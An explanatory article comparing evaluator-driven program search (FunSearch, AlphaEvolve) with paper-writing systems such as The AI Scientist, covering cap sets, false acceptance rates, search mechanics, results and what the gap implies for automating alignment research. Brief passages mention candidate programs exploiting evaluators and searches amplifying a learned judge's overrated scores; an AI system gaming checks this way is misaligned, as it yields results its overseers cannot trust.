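# Automated discovery with and without an evaluator function, and what the comparison implies for alignment research

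## What is an evaluator function, and which discovery systems depend on one?

Automated discovery is the use of software to produce new results in science and mathematics. People set the task, and the software does most of the remaining work. Researchers have tried this since at least the 1970s, with programs such as DENDRAL in chemistry and the Automated Mathematician. Current systems get their ideas from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and follow one of two different designs.

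In evolutionary program search, a language model repeatedly modifies earlier programs, a checking program scores every result, and the search builds on the highest-scoring programs. Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) and AlphaEvolve (2025) work this way. A paper-writing system takes research from an idea to a finished manuscript. The best-known example is The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI built with university researchers. The AI Scientist has no program that checks whether the paper's claim is true.

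Whether that missing check explains the difference in results also matters for AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. Some alignment researchers would like to hand much of this work to AI systems. If automated research goes well only where a checking program exists, how much alignment work they can safely hand over depends on how much of it a program can check.

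### The definition

An evaluator function, or evaluator, is a program that takes a candidate and returns one or more scores. The discovery system proposes the candidate, which is usually a program or the object that a program builds. People write the evaluator before the search starts. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function *h* from a solution to a set of numbers, where higher is better by convention. *h* is implemented as a Python function called "evaluate" that returns a dictionary of named scores. The AlphaEvolve system calls this function on every candidate and cannot modify it, as *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use the system, notes.

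Evaluators are most useful for problems that are "easy to evaluate" but typically "hard to solve", in the words of Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, the paper that introduced FunSearch. Their model case is the NP-complete optimization problem. A program can score a proposed answer to such a problem in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, but most computer scientists believe that no program can find the best answer that quickly.

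### A check small enough to do by hand

FunSearch's main test problem shows how much easier it can be to check an answer than to find one. The problem concerns points with *n* coordinates, each of them 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three distinct points sum to zero in every coordinate, counting modulo 3 (so 3 becomes 0, 4 becomes 1, and so on). Geometrically, no three points in the set lie on a line, if lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The goal is to find the largest cap set for a given *n*.

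With *n* = 2 the points form a 3-by-3 grid. It has nine points and twelve lines, and the largest cap set has four points, as Fawzi (2026), in *FunSearch*, a set of slides by one of the system's creators, notes. Suppose the candidate is {00, 01, 10, 11}. Four points make four triples, and the evaluator has to add up each one:

| Triple | Sum modulo 3 |
|---|---|
| 00, 01, 10 | 11 |
| 00, 01, 11 | 12 |
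| 00, 10, 11 | 21 |
| 01, 10, 11 | 22 |

None of the sums is 00, so the candidate passes, and its score is its size, 4. If the point 22 is added, the set is no longer a cap set, because 00, 11 and 22 sum to 33, which is 00 modulo 3. FunSearch's evaluator then returns "None" instead of a score. The other four unused points fail too, because each sums to 00 with two points already in the set: 02 with 00 and 01, 12 with 10 and 11, 20 with 00 and 10, and 21 with 01 and 11.

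This check remains easy even when the problem is too large to search exhaustively. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3<sup>1600</sup>, far beyond any brute-force method. But any two points determine the third point on their line, so a program can check a candidate with 512 points by going through its 130,816 pairs and looking up one point for each. A laptop can do this easily.

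A passing score shows that a cap set of that size exists, so this kind of search can raise the lower bound on the maximum size. It can't establish an upper bound, because showing that no larger set exists would take a proof about all possible sets.

Fast checking alone isn't quite enough. FunSearch's creators say it worked best on problems with an efficient evaluator, scores that measure *how much* better one candidate is than another, and a program skeleton with one isolated part to improve. They therefore left theorem proving out of scope, because they saw no obvious way to give an attempted proof a rich enough score. Formal proof checkers such as Lean, which mechanically verify every step of a proof written in their language, return only yes or no. They are still evaluators, but they are less helpful to a search that proceeds by small improvements.

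### Where evaluators exist

Mathematics is the clearest case, but other fields use evaluators too. An AlphaEvolve evaluator may train a machine-learning model and measure its performance, and Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate. Several open-source systems follow the same pattern, and *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) names OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. The DeepEvolve paper, *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), defines a scientific problem as a set of questions with known answers and a function that compares an algorithm's answers with the known ones. Running the algorithm and comparing its answers must both finish within minutes or hours. Predicting the properties of molecules and packing circles into a square both fit this definition.

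Those two examples show that an evaluator's score isn't always the quantity people care about. If the circles fit, the sum of their radii is exactly what the mathematician wanted. A score on a set of molecules is also exact, but it only measures how well the algorithm works on those molecules. The chemist wants an algorithm that works on other molecules, and the score is only evidence of that.

Much of science has no evaluator. AlphaEvolve's scope excludes tasks that need manual experiments, though users can add grades from a separate language model for qualities that are hard to write down as code, such as the simplicity of a program. A language model used this way is called a learned judge. It returns numbers, as an exact check does, but their connection to the truth is much weaker. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026), a paper on what evidence should license an AI-generated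 claim, describes the view behind AlphaEvolve-like systems as roughly equating knowing something with constructing an object that a verifier accepts. This view limits science to the domains that have verifiers.

### Scoring a candidate and checking a claim

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) argues that earlier systems were limited in what they could discover because they were tied to "rigorously-defined search spaces and objectives". To avoid this restriction, its system starts from a broad research direction and some simple code, then picks an idea, runs experiments and writes a paper. The original version cost less than $15 per paper.

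Paper-writing systems also compute numbers. For example, a system might change how a small language model trains, run the new code and get a lower error. A real program computes that error, just as one computes the size of a cap set. But the paper's claim that the new method improves training also depends on four things the program doesn't test: whether the code implements the method the paper describes, whether the older method had a fair chance in the comparison, whether the gain exceeds the ordinary variation between runs, and whether the effect holds beyond the one small dataset.

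Scoring a candidate can differ from checking a claim. For the cap set, the evaluator does both at once, because the claim is "here is a cap set with four points" and the evaluator verifies exactly that. For the paper, getting from the number to the claim takes someone's judgement.

The AI Scientist gets that judgement from the Automated Reviewer, a learned judge that combines five language-model reviews into an accept or reject decision. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, compares these decisions with those of a real machine-learning conference. The reviewer accepted 45% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and 52% in a newer set that the underlying model could not have seen in training. It rejected 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted. In an earlier conference experiment, human reviewers accepted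 17% of rejected papers and rejected 52% of accepted ones, so people err more towards rejection. All of these figures measure agreement with a conference's decisions, and they can't be used to work out how often the reviewer passes a *false* claim.

### Why false acceptances matter so much

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad candidates that a check passes. When good candidates are rare, this rate matters more than any other property of the check.

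Let *p* be the share of candidates that are good. Suppose the check passes good candidates at rate *t* and bad ones at rate *f*. Out of all candidates, a share *pt* is good and passes, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* is bad and passes anyway. So the good share of everything that passes is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Take a million candidates of which one in a thousand is good, and a check that passes 90% of the good ones:

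| False acceptance rate *f* | Good candidates that pass | Bad candidates that pass | Good share of what passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 900 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| 0.001 | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0 | 900 | 0 | 100% |

Good candidates are so rare here that when a check rejects nine out of ten bad ones, more than 99% of what passes is still bad. Even if the check lets through only one bad candidate in a thousand, most of what passes is bad.

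Wrongly rejecting good candidates does far less harm than wrongly accepting bad ones. If *t* falls from 0.9 to 0.45 while *f* is 0, everything that passes is still good, and the search needs twice as many candidates to find one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, make the same point about language models that generate answers until one passes a check. More attempts can compensate for a proof checker's wrong rejections, but they can't reduce the chance that an answer is wrong after passing unit tests (small programs that run code on sample inputs) or a learned judge, because the number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula for that chance. In their coding experiments, some weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, however many attempts they had.

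*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) applies an equivalent formula to human science, with statistical significance as the check. Its example is a study that tests 100,000 gene variants for a link to schizophrenia, perhaps ten of which are actually linked to it. With a 60% chance of detecting a real link and the usual 5% false positive rate, a variant that just reaches significance has about a 0.12% chance of being a real finding. If the investigators also skew their analysis so that a tenth of the results that should have been negative come out positive, that chance drops to 0.044%.

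*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, compares two checkers on a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model doing the same job rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, an *f* of 0.336. If only one answer in a thousand were correct, about 0.25% of the answers the language model accepted would be correct. The rule-based checker's result comes from one finite test, so it doesn't prove that the checker's *f* is exactly zero.

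The Automated Reviewer has an easier job because papers start from much better odds than one in a thousand. The conference had accepted about 35% of the older papers in the reviewer's test. With the reviewer's error rates, the formula gives a share of about 50% among the papers the reviewer passes, which is some help but nowhere near enough to certify a result. The odds are far lower for open problems. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model to get its results, and such a search is only usable if *f* is very close to zero.

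The formula also makes a search look better than it is in one respect, because it treats *f* as fixed. If a bad candidate gets a high score, a search that builds on its highest scorers will produce more like it. Gupta and Joshi found something similar in language model training, where errors that a model could learn to trigger did more damage than random ones. Also, *f* = 0 applies only to the exact question that the evaluator encodes. Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, so if someone mistyped the problem, the proof is valid for the wrong problem.

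People hope to automate alignment research mainly because it could make the work faster. AI models now help build their successors, and *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) asks whether they can also speed up alignment research so that it keeps pace. But the UK AI Security Institute warns in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that alignment involves many tasks with no clear evaluation criteria, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. For those tasks nobody knows *f*, and there is little reason to think it is small.

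## How do FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search?

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve keep their scored programs in a database and build each new prompt from some of the best ones. The language model doesn't change during a search, so all the progress accumulates in the database.

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve differ mainly in how much of the program the language model may rewrite and how long each evaluation may take. FunSearch is the simpler system.

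### The skeleton and the priority function

A FunSearch user starts by writing a short Python file. For the cap set problem, the file has three important functions: `solve` builds a set of points, `evaluate` scores the set, and `priority` takes a point and returns a number. `solve` tries to add the points with the highest numbers first.

FunSearch changes only the "priority" function, and the rest of the file is a fixed skeleton. In the seed program, "priority" is one line that returns 0.0 for every point.

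"Solve" is a greedy algorithm, meaning that it takes the best available option at each step and never goes back:

1. Compute the priority of all 3<sup>*n*</sup> points.
2. Add the remaining point with the highest priority. If several points tie, take the one that comes first in numerical order.
3. For every point already in the set, find the third point on the line through it and the new point, and rule that third point out.
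4. Go back to step 2 until no points remain.

Step 3 rules out every point that would complete a line, so a bad "priority" function gives a small cap set, but never an invalid one. *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "hard-soft" setting, in which the language model's code can be imprecise because a rigorous program surrounds it. Google used the same idea when it applied AlphaEvolve to job scheduling in its data centres. The existing scheduler determines which machines can run a job, and the evolved function only ranks them.

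A fixed skeleton limits which programs the search can find. Romera-Paredes and colleagues accept this because the language model then works only on the hardest part and has fewer chances to break the parts that already work. They tested the choice on a related problem, finding a large "admissible set" (a recipe for combining small cap sets into bigger ones). With the skeleton, FunSearch found the complete set in two of five runs. Without it, the model had to write code that listed all the candidate points in order, and none of the five runs found the complete set. Five runs is a small sample, but the sets found without the skeleton were also smaller on average.

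### From priorities to a cap set

The three-dimensional case is enough to show how a better priority function produces a bigger cap set. It has 27 points, and its largest cap set has nine.

The seed program gives every point the same priority, so "solve" goes through them in numerical order. It adds 000 and 001, which rules out 002. It then adds 010 and 011, and continues until it has the eight points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. It can't use any point that contains a 2. For example, changing the 2 in 012 to a 0 or a 1 gives 010 or 011, and these three points form a line. The same argument works in any number of dimensions, so the seed program always scores 2<sup>*n*</sup>, which is 8 here.

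Suppose the language model now proposes this function:

```
def priority(el, n):
    return 1.0 if el[2] == (el[0]**2 + el[1]**2) % 3 else 0.0
```

It gives priority 1 to the nine points whose third coordinate equals the sum of the squares of the first two, modulo 3: 000, 011, 021, 101, 112, 122, 201, 212 and 222. No three of these lie on a line, so "solve" adds all nine before it reaches any other point. Those nine rule out the other 18, so the new function scores 9, which is the maximum and beats the seed's score.

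This function is only useful in three dimensions. In eight dimensions, the seed program scores 256, and the function FunSearch found scores 512. That function has 30 lines of nested conditions and arithmetic, most of which nobody would have thought to write by hand.

None of these functions use information about which points are already in the set. Romera-Paredes and colleagues were surprised that such a simple class of programs works so well. They also tried priority functions that take the current set into account, and got no improvement.

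### Prompts, scoring and islands

To build a prompt, FunSearch takes two earlier priority functions and sorts them by score. It renames the worse one "priority_v0" and the better one "priority_v1", then adds the first line of a function called "priority_v2" and leaves the body for the language model to fill in. With two functions in the prompt, the model can pick up a pattern and continue it. Using two functions worked better than using one, and using more than two added little.

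The team used Codey, a Google model trained on code, without training it further on their problems. They chose a fast model over a better but slower one because the search needed many attempts. Each prompt produced four new functions.

The evaluator then runs each new program on the chosen inputs, which for cap sets are values of *n*, and combines the results into one score, such as their average. In the cap set experiments, each program had 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory. FunSearch discards any program that crashes, exceeds these limits or produces an invalid output.

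A search like this can easily get stuck when every program is a variation on one fairly good program and no small change improves any of them. FunSearch therefore keeps ten separate sub-populations, called islands. Both programs in a prompt come from the same island, and the new program goes back to that island. Every four hours, FunSearch empties the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island. In the admissible set test, a version with only one island found large sets but never the complete one.

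Within an island, FunSearch groups programs that have identical scores on every input, since these probably do much the same thing. It picks a group first and then a program from it, with a preference for shorter programs. The probability of picking group *i*, with score *s<sub>i</sub>*, is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*s<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*s<sub>j</sub>*/*T*).

*T* is a "temperature" that controls how strongly the choice favours high scores. It starts at 0.1, falls towards zero as the island gains 30,000 programs, and then jumps back to 0.1. Even at 0.1, a group that scores one point more than another is about 22,000 (e<sup>10</sup>) times as likely to be picked. An island therefore nearly always builds on its best group, so much of the variety in the search has to come from having ten islands.

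FunSearch typically runs 15 copies of the language model in parallel and uses about 150 processors to evaluate programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues estimate that an admissible set experiment with two million programs takes two days and costs $800 to $1,400 on rented hardware.

### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve also starts from a working program, but its user can let it change much more of that program. The user marks each block of code that may change with a comment line before and after it. The code outside these blocks is the skeleton. The seed program has to run, but it can be very crude, with functions that just return constants.

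Novikov and colleagues illustrate the cycle with a program that trains an image classifier. The network's design and training settings are inside marked blocks. The "evaluate" function is outside them and returns a dictionary with entries such as accuracy.

At the start of each cycle, the program database supplies a parent program to improve and several other programs as inspiration. The prompt contains all of these programs and their scores. It can also include written instructions, equations or whole research papers. To add variety, the system can choose at random between alternative wordings written by the user, and the language model can write its own instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

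The language model outputs a list of search-and-replace edits, each of which quotes the exact lines to find in the parent program and gives the lines that replace them. In the image classifier example, the model's edits expand the network from three blocks to six and switch to a training method that discourages large weights. These edits let the model change several distant parts of a long program without rewriting the whole program. If the code is short, the user can ask for a full rewrite instead.

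AlphaEvolve (2025) used two language models. The faster one, Gemini 2.0 Flash, produced most of the proposals, and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones.

AlphaEvolve applies the edits to get a new program, which it sends to the evaluator. Evaluation can happen in stages, called a cascade. The program first runs on a small scale to catch obvious faults, then goes through increasingly difficult tests. It moves on to the next test only if it did well enough on all the earlier ones.

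The cascade can save a lot of computing. Suppose the full test takes ten hours, a quick test takes six minutes, and one program in twenty passes the quick test. Then 1,000 programs need 100 hours of quick tests and 500 hours of full tests, instead of 10,000 hours of full tests. The cascade will sometimes drop a program that would have done well on the later tests, but more attempts can make up for that.

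The evaluator can return several scores at once. For example, AlphaEvolve looked for ways to multiply two matrices using as few multiplications of individual numbers as possible. Each candidate was a search algorithm, which the evaluator ran from many random starting points. The evaluator scored each algorithm on the lowest number of multiplications it reached and on the share of starting points from which it reached that number. Many programs tie on the first score because it is always a whole number, so the second is used to distinguish them by reliability. The evaluator also rounded every entry in the solution to the nearest whole or half number before checking it, so that any success was exact.

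Novikov and colleagues report that using several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suggest that programs that do well on different scores tend to have different structures, which makes the prompts more varied.

Finally, the new program and its scores go into the database. AlphaEvolve's database combines islands with MAP-Elites, a method that groups programs by their features and keeps the best one in each group. An unusual program can therefore stay in the database even if others score higher.

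### Where a language model does the grading

AlphaEvolve's users can add a learned judge to grade qualities such as simplicity. They can use the grade in two ways, which carry quite different risks.

The first way is to use the language model's grade as a filter on top of an exact check, so that a program has to pass both. The model may wrongly reject some good programs or keep some that aren't simple, but its mistakes can't let an invalid solution through, because the exact check still rejects any set that isn't a cap set.

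The second way is to add the grade to the dictionary of scores. The search then optimizes it like every other score, so it can end up building on programs that the judge overrated. An exact evaluator remains correct no matter how many programs the search tries, but this isn't guaranteed for a language model's grade.

Novikov and colleagues say they haven't optimised AlphaEvolve for evaluation by language models. They think such evaluation might work better for assessing high-level ideas, before there is any code to run.

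### The two systems compared

The AlphaEvolve developers, several of whom also built FunSearch, summarise the differences in a table, reworded here:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | One function | A whole code file |
| Length of the evolved code | Up to 10–20 lines | Up to hundreds of lines |
| Programming language | Python | Any |
| Time to evaluate one program | At most 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, in parallel, on accelerators (chips such as GPUs) |
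| Language model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | The best available, which improve results |
| Contents of the prompt | Earlier programs only | Earlier programs, background material and feedback |
| Scores optimised | One | One or several |

These are typical values and not the results of a controlled comparison. FunSearch's own 512-point function is longer than 20 lines, for example.

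The longer each evaluation takes, the fewer programs a search can test with the same computing power. At 30 seconds each, a million programs need at most about 8,300 hours of processor time, or two and a half days on 140 processors. At 100 hours each, they would need 100 million hours. AlphaEvolve can use long evaluations only because it needs far fewer samples.

It's less clear how much a better language model helps. Ellenberg and colleagues ran their own version of FunSearch with seven models and found little relation between a model's price and its results. GPT-4o, the most expensive, was the best on one problem, average on the second and among the worst on the third. These results fit the FunSearch column of the table.

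*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* compares AlphaEvolve's performance with a cheap model and with one that costs 15 to 30 times as much per token (a word or part of a word). On an easy problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to beat the best published result, but the total cost was still lower, at a few dollars. On a harder problem, it couldn't find the most elaborate constructions. Some runs that used only expensive models did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the cheaper models added variety.

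### Evolving an object, a constructor or a search algorithm

Users also have to decide what the evolving program should produce. Suppose the goal is to make as many connections as possible among 50 points without any three points forming a triangle or any four forming a closed loop. There are three main ways to set this up.

The candidate can be the object itself, here a list of connections, as it often is in older evolutionary methods. But there are 1,225 possible connections, so exploring by changing one at a time is slow. Using a language model for such small changes also takes a lot of compute.

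The candidate can instead be a constructor, a program that builds the object from scratch. In FunSearch, for example, a priority function and its skeleton together build a cap set. Many of the best mathematical objects are highly symmetric, and a short program can describe them. The Hoffman–Singleton graph, the best network in this example, is one of them. Most mediocre networks have no short description, so a search through short programs skips them. People can also read a constructor and learn from it.

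The third choice is a search algorithm, a program that looks for a good object within a fixed time, say 100 or 1,000 seconds. AlphaEvolve's users chose this for most of their mathematical problems. Each program tries to improve on the best object found so far and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can then lead to millions of fast attempts by ordinary code. The most successful programs tend to make big changes to poor objects early in a run and fine adjustments to very good objects later. AlphaEvolve can chain these programs together, and several of them often contribute to the final object.

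Novikov and colleagues suspect that constructors suit highly symmetric problems and that search algorithms suit the rest. The drawback is that people often can't understand how a search algorithm found its answer. This doesn't make the answer less reliable, because the evaluator checks the object regardless of how it was found.

AlphaEvolve can also look for one program that constructs solutions to a problem for every size *n*, which *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* calls "generalizer mode". This worked better when the prompt only included the best earlier solutions for small *n*, apparently because less data pushed the search towards simpler ideas. The evaluator can only test the program on a limited number of sizes, so someone still has to prove that the construction works for all of them.

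### What people supply

People supply the problem, the evaluator, the seed program and any background knowledge before a search starts. Each of these can change the result.

Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, mathematicians from outside Google, suggested most of the open mathematical problems in the first AlphaEvolve paper and advised on how to state them. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports that setting up a problem takes, on average, no more than a few hours.

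The evaluator has to measure progress as well as success. One problem in that paper is to find a set of cylinders that all touch each other. The obvious score is the number of cylinders that touch, but this stays the same when two cylinders move closer without meeting. A score based on the distances between them made the search faster and more successful. People also have to design the score so that the search doesn't settle on a trivial solution, and the paper describes the choice of evaluator as critical to the quality of the results.

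The seed program and its skeleton matter just as much, because how well a priority function works depends on the skeleton it is used with. Ellenberg and colleagues looked for long lists of whole numbers that fit into a short interval and meet a condition about division by primes. In one setup they describe, the priority function ranks the numbers and the skeleton adds them in order. Even a constant function then gives a nearly optimal list for small intervals. In the other, the priority function decides which numbers to remove, and a constant function leaves a list of two numbers at best. They chose the second setup to test how well the search could evolve, and they acknowledge that it may make records harder to reach.

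Background knowledge can be as little as one sentence. A Nikodym set is a collection of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points are all in the collection. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. When the side length *q* of a two-dimensional grid is a square number, mathematicians knew how to leave out roughly *q*<sup>3/2</sup> of the *q*<sup>2</sup> points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of *q* log *q* points, which is far fewer when *q* is large. After the researchers told it that a set of the smaller size was possible, but not how to build one, it improved immediately and eventually found several different sets of that size.

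The same researchers say that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem was using it. This is their impression from many runs, not the result of a controlled experiment, but the Nikodym case shows how an expert could help.

Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, which rules out tasks that require manual experiments. In the natural sciences, researchers can simulate or automate only some experiments. Even with an evaluator, AlphaEvolve can struggle if the score doesn't rise gradually as candidates improve.

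### Evaluators in open and commercial versions

These systems run code that no person has read, so where and how the evaluator runs affects security. The FunSearch team used an internal sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps a program from affecting the rest of the computer. The open version by Ellenberg and colleagues also offers sandboxes, and it checks every program for dangerous operations, such as operating system calls, before running it. With the open version, the user writes the evaluator, skeleton and seed function in one small Python file and picks a language model from an outside provider.

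A cheap search of this kind seems to benefit more from restarting than from running longer. With one inexpensive model, eight short runs cost $4 in total, while a single long run cost $25. The best short run beat the long runs on two problems and tied with the better of two long runs on the third. The researchers suggest that the language model is too strongly influenced by its own earlier programs, which are in every prompt.

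Google now sells AlphaEvolve as a cloud service. It began as a private preview, and *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems* (Beyer, 2026) announced its release to all Google Cloud customers on July 9, 2026. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the service provides the language models, the program database and the part that builds prompts. Customers have to design and build the evaluator themselves, because it depends on their problem.

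InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) reports that the evaluator also runs on the customer's own hardware, which could be a laptop or a supercomputer. This helps companies with code they can't share. In a Google beginner's tutorial on packing circles into a square, the cloud service only generates the candidates, and the user's computer runs and scores them. Google Cloud's *Use AlphaEvolve* describes an AI assistant that advises on whether a problem is suitable and how to write its evaluator.

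Google's written advice, Google Cloud's *Evaluator implementation patterns*, divides an evaluator into three tiers:

- **Validation** tests whether the code runs and whether it is safe and permitted to run. A program that fails gets a score such as −10,000, and AlphaEvolve ignores it.
- **Verification** tests whether the program gives correct results and respects the problem's constraints.
- **Evaluation** measures performance, either directly or through a calculation, a simulation or data kept separate from the search.

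In its guidance, Google advises users to compute scores with ordinary code, not a language model, and to give partial credit. A program that passes four out of five tests should score 0.8, because a result of "None" would make AlphaEvolve ignore a program that is nearly right. Even a candidate that breaks a constraint every real solution must satisfy should lose points according to how far it is from being acceptable. But Google also suggests penalties of −10,000 at the verification stage to stop programs from exploiting the evaluator. Users have to decide which failures deserve partial credit and which deserve the large penalty.

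FunSearch is stricter, because it discards every invalid output. Partial credit gives the search more information, but a program can then score fairly well and still be wrong, so the final result needs a separate pass-or-fail check before anyone relies on it. Novikov and colleagues did something similar when AlphaEvolve sped up low-level code that Google uses to run language models. During the search, the evaluator compared each new version with the original on random inputs, which is quick but can miss rare errors. Human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input.

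## What have these systems discovered, and how much credit does the search deserve?

FunSearch's best-known result is a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, where the previous record was 496. Romera-Paredes and colleagues ran the search 140 times, and only four runs reached 512. Nobody knows whether a larger set exists, because mathematicians have found the maximum only up to six dimensions.

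Mathematicians care more about how fast the maximum grows with *n*. For large *n* it grows roughly like *C*<sup>*n*</sup>, where *C* is a constant called the capacity. A 2017 proof shows that *C* is at most 2.756. FunSearch found an admissible set that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184. People then read the program that built this set and saw that it treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the next search to symmetric sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202. Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe their improvement to the lower bound as the largest in 20 years, though it closes about 0.4% of the gap between 2.2180 and 2.756.

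The search was much more reliable on admissible sets than on cap sets. All 15 runs, five on each of three versions of the problem, beat the old lower bound. The team also tried a conventional solver, splitting each problem into 1,024 cases and giving each case at least 50 hours. The solver completed only the smallest of five admissible sets without extra guidance, and three with constraints that earlier researchers had designed by hand. FunSearch completed four without guidance and all five once it could use the symmetry.

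FunSearch's other main result is a rule for online bin packing, in which items arrive one at a time and each must be packed before the next appears. The aim is to use as few bins as possible. Two standard rules are "first fit", which picks the first bin with enough room, and "best fit", which picks the fullest bin with enough room. On one family of test problems with 10,000 items, first fit used 4.20% more bins than the ideal and best fit used 3.90% more. The rules from ten FunSearch runs averaged 0.44% more. The search had trained on problems with 5,000 items, so its rules also worked on problems twice that size.

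### AlphaEvolve's first results

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that, applied twice, reduces this to 49. In May 2025 Novikov and colleagues announced that AlphaEvolve had found a method that needs only 48 for matrices of complex numbers. The method also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so the saving compounds in larger calculations.

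The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75% of them, improved on it in 20%, and did worse in about 5%. One improvement was on the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the record in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593.

Google has used some of AlphaEvolve's programs in its own business:

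- A scheduling rule recovers on average 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. It had been in use for over a year by May 2025.
- A faster way to divide up large matrix multiplications sped up one component of Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%.
- A change to low-level code made FlashAttention, a common component of language models, up to 32.5% faster.
- A simplified arithmetic circuit went into the design of a forthcoming Google chip.

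These gains may well be worth more money than any of the mathematics, but they're company figures, and outsiders can't repeat the measurements.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* acknowledges that by November 2025 other researchers had improved on several of AlphaEvolve's first mathematical results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) introduces a similar open-source system and reports that it matches or surpasses AlphaEvolve on five of nine benchmarks. The improvements can be tiny. When packing 26 circles into a square, AlphaEvolve reached a sum of the radii of 2.63586, and the open-source ShinkaEvolve has since reached 2.63598, an improvement of 0.005%.

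The 48-multiplication method and the 593 spheres were records when Google announced them. Neither comes with a proof that nothing better exists, so both could be beaten.

### The 67-problem study

In November 2025, two of AlphaEvolve's users at Google, along with Gómez-Serrano and Tao, reported how it did on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several, and fell short of it on others. The researchers reported every problem they tried, including the failures and those they attempted only briefly.

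Many of the improvements are small. A Kakeya set is a collection of points in a finite grid that contains a line in every direction, and the aim is to make it as small as possible. In three dimensions, with a prime side length *p*, the best known set had *p*<sup>3</sup>/4 + 7*p*<sup>2</sup>/8 points plus a further term of at most some multiple of *p*. AlphaEvolve improved only that last term. For every prime that is one more than a multiple of 4, it found a set with exactly *p*<sup>3</sup>/4 + 7*p*<sup>2</sup>/8 − 1/8 points.

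In four dimensions, AlphaEvolve's set was identical to a published one, up to trivial changes, outside a three-dimensional part of the grid. The researchers hadn't given AlphaEvolve the paper that contained the published set, though the language model could have seen it in training. They think someone could have found the new set by conventional trial and error, but only after a long time.

AlphaEvolve's failures and partial successes were sometimes useful too. For Nikodym sets in three dimensions, it proposed a construction from complicated surfaces that was hard to analyse. The researchers used simpler surfaces instead and added some ideas of their own, which gave a better construction than both AlphaEvolve's and the previous best. Tao is writing this up as a separate paper.

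The study concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas takes a long time to work out. It probably isn't the right tool for problems that need a deep new idea. This is a fairly modest claim from people who had good reason to be enthusiastic, and it fits the Kakeya results well.

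### Cheaper searches in 2026

People outside the large laboratories can now run searches like these for a few dollars. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues, 2026) used OpenEvolve on a problem about grids of zeros and ones. The goal is to fit in as many ones as possible without any three rows and three columns having ones at all nine crossings. The maximum is called a Zarankiewicz number.

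The researchers tried 51 grid sizes at a cost of about $15 to $30 each. For 44 of them, mathematicians had an upper bound but no exact answer. In three of the 44, the search found a grid that reached the upper bound, which settles the exact value. The maximum for an 11-by-21 grid, for example, is 116 ones. The search contributed only the grids to these three results, since people had already proved the upper bounds.

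The search found new lower bounds for the other 41 sizes. As far as the researchers know, nobody had published explicit lower bounds for these sizes, so the search had no earlier results to beat. The remaining seven of the 51 sizes had known answers and served as a test. The search reached the correct value for four and a value that was too low for three, so some of the 41 new bounds are probably below the true values as well.

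*LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) describes an even simpler system, with about 400 lines of code running on one home computer. It broke ten records on Packomania, a website that has collected the best known circle packings since 1998. The problem is again to maximise the total radius of the circles in a square, this time with 101 to 114 circles. The new packings beat the old records by 2.4% to 5.4%, and using the language model cost $27.72.

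The language model deserves little of the credit. Sander's table shows that the seed program had beaten all ten records before the model proposed any changes. The model's changes account for less than a quarter of the total gain.

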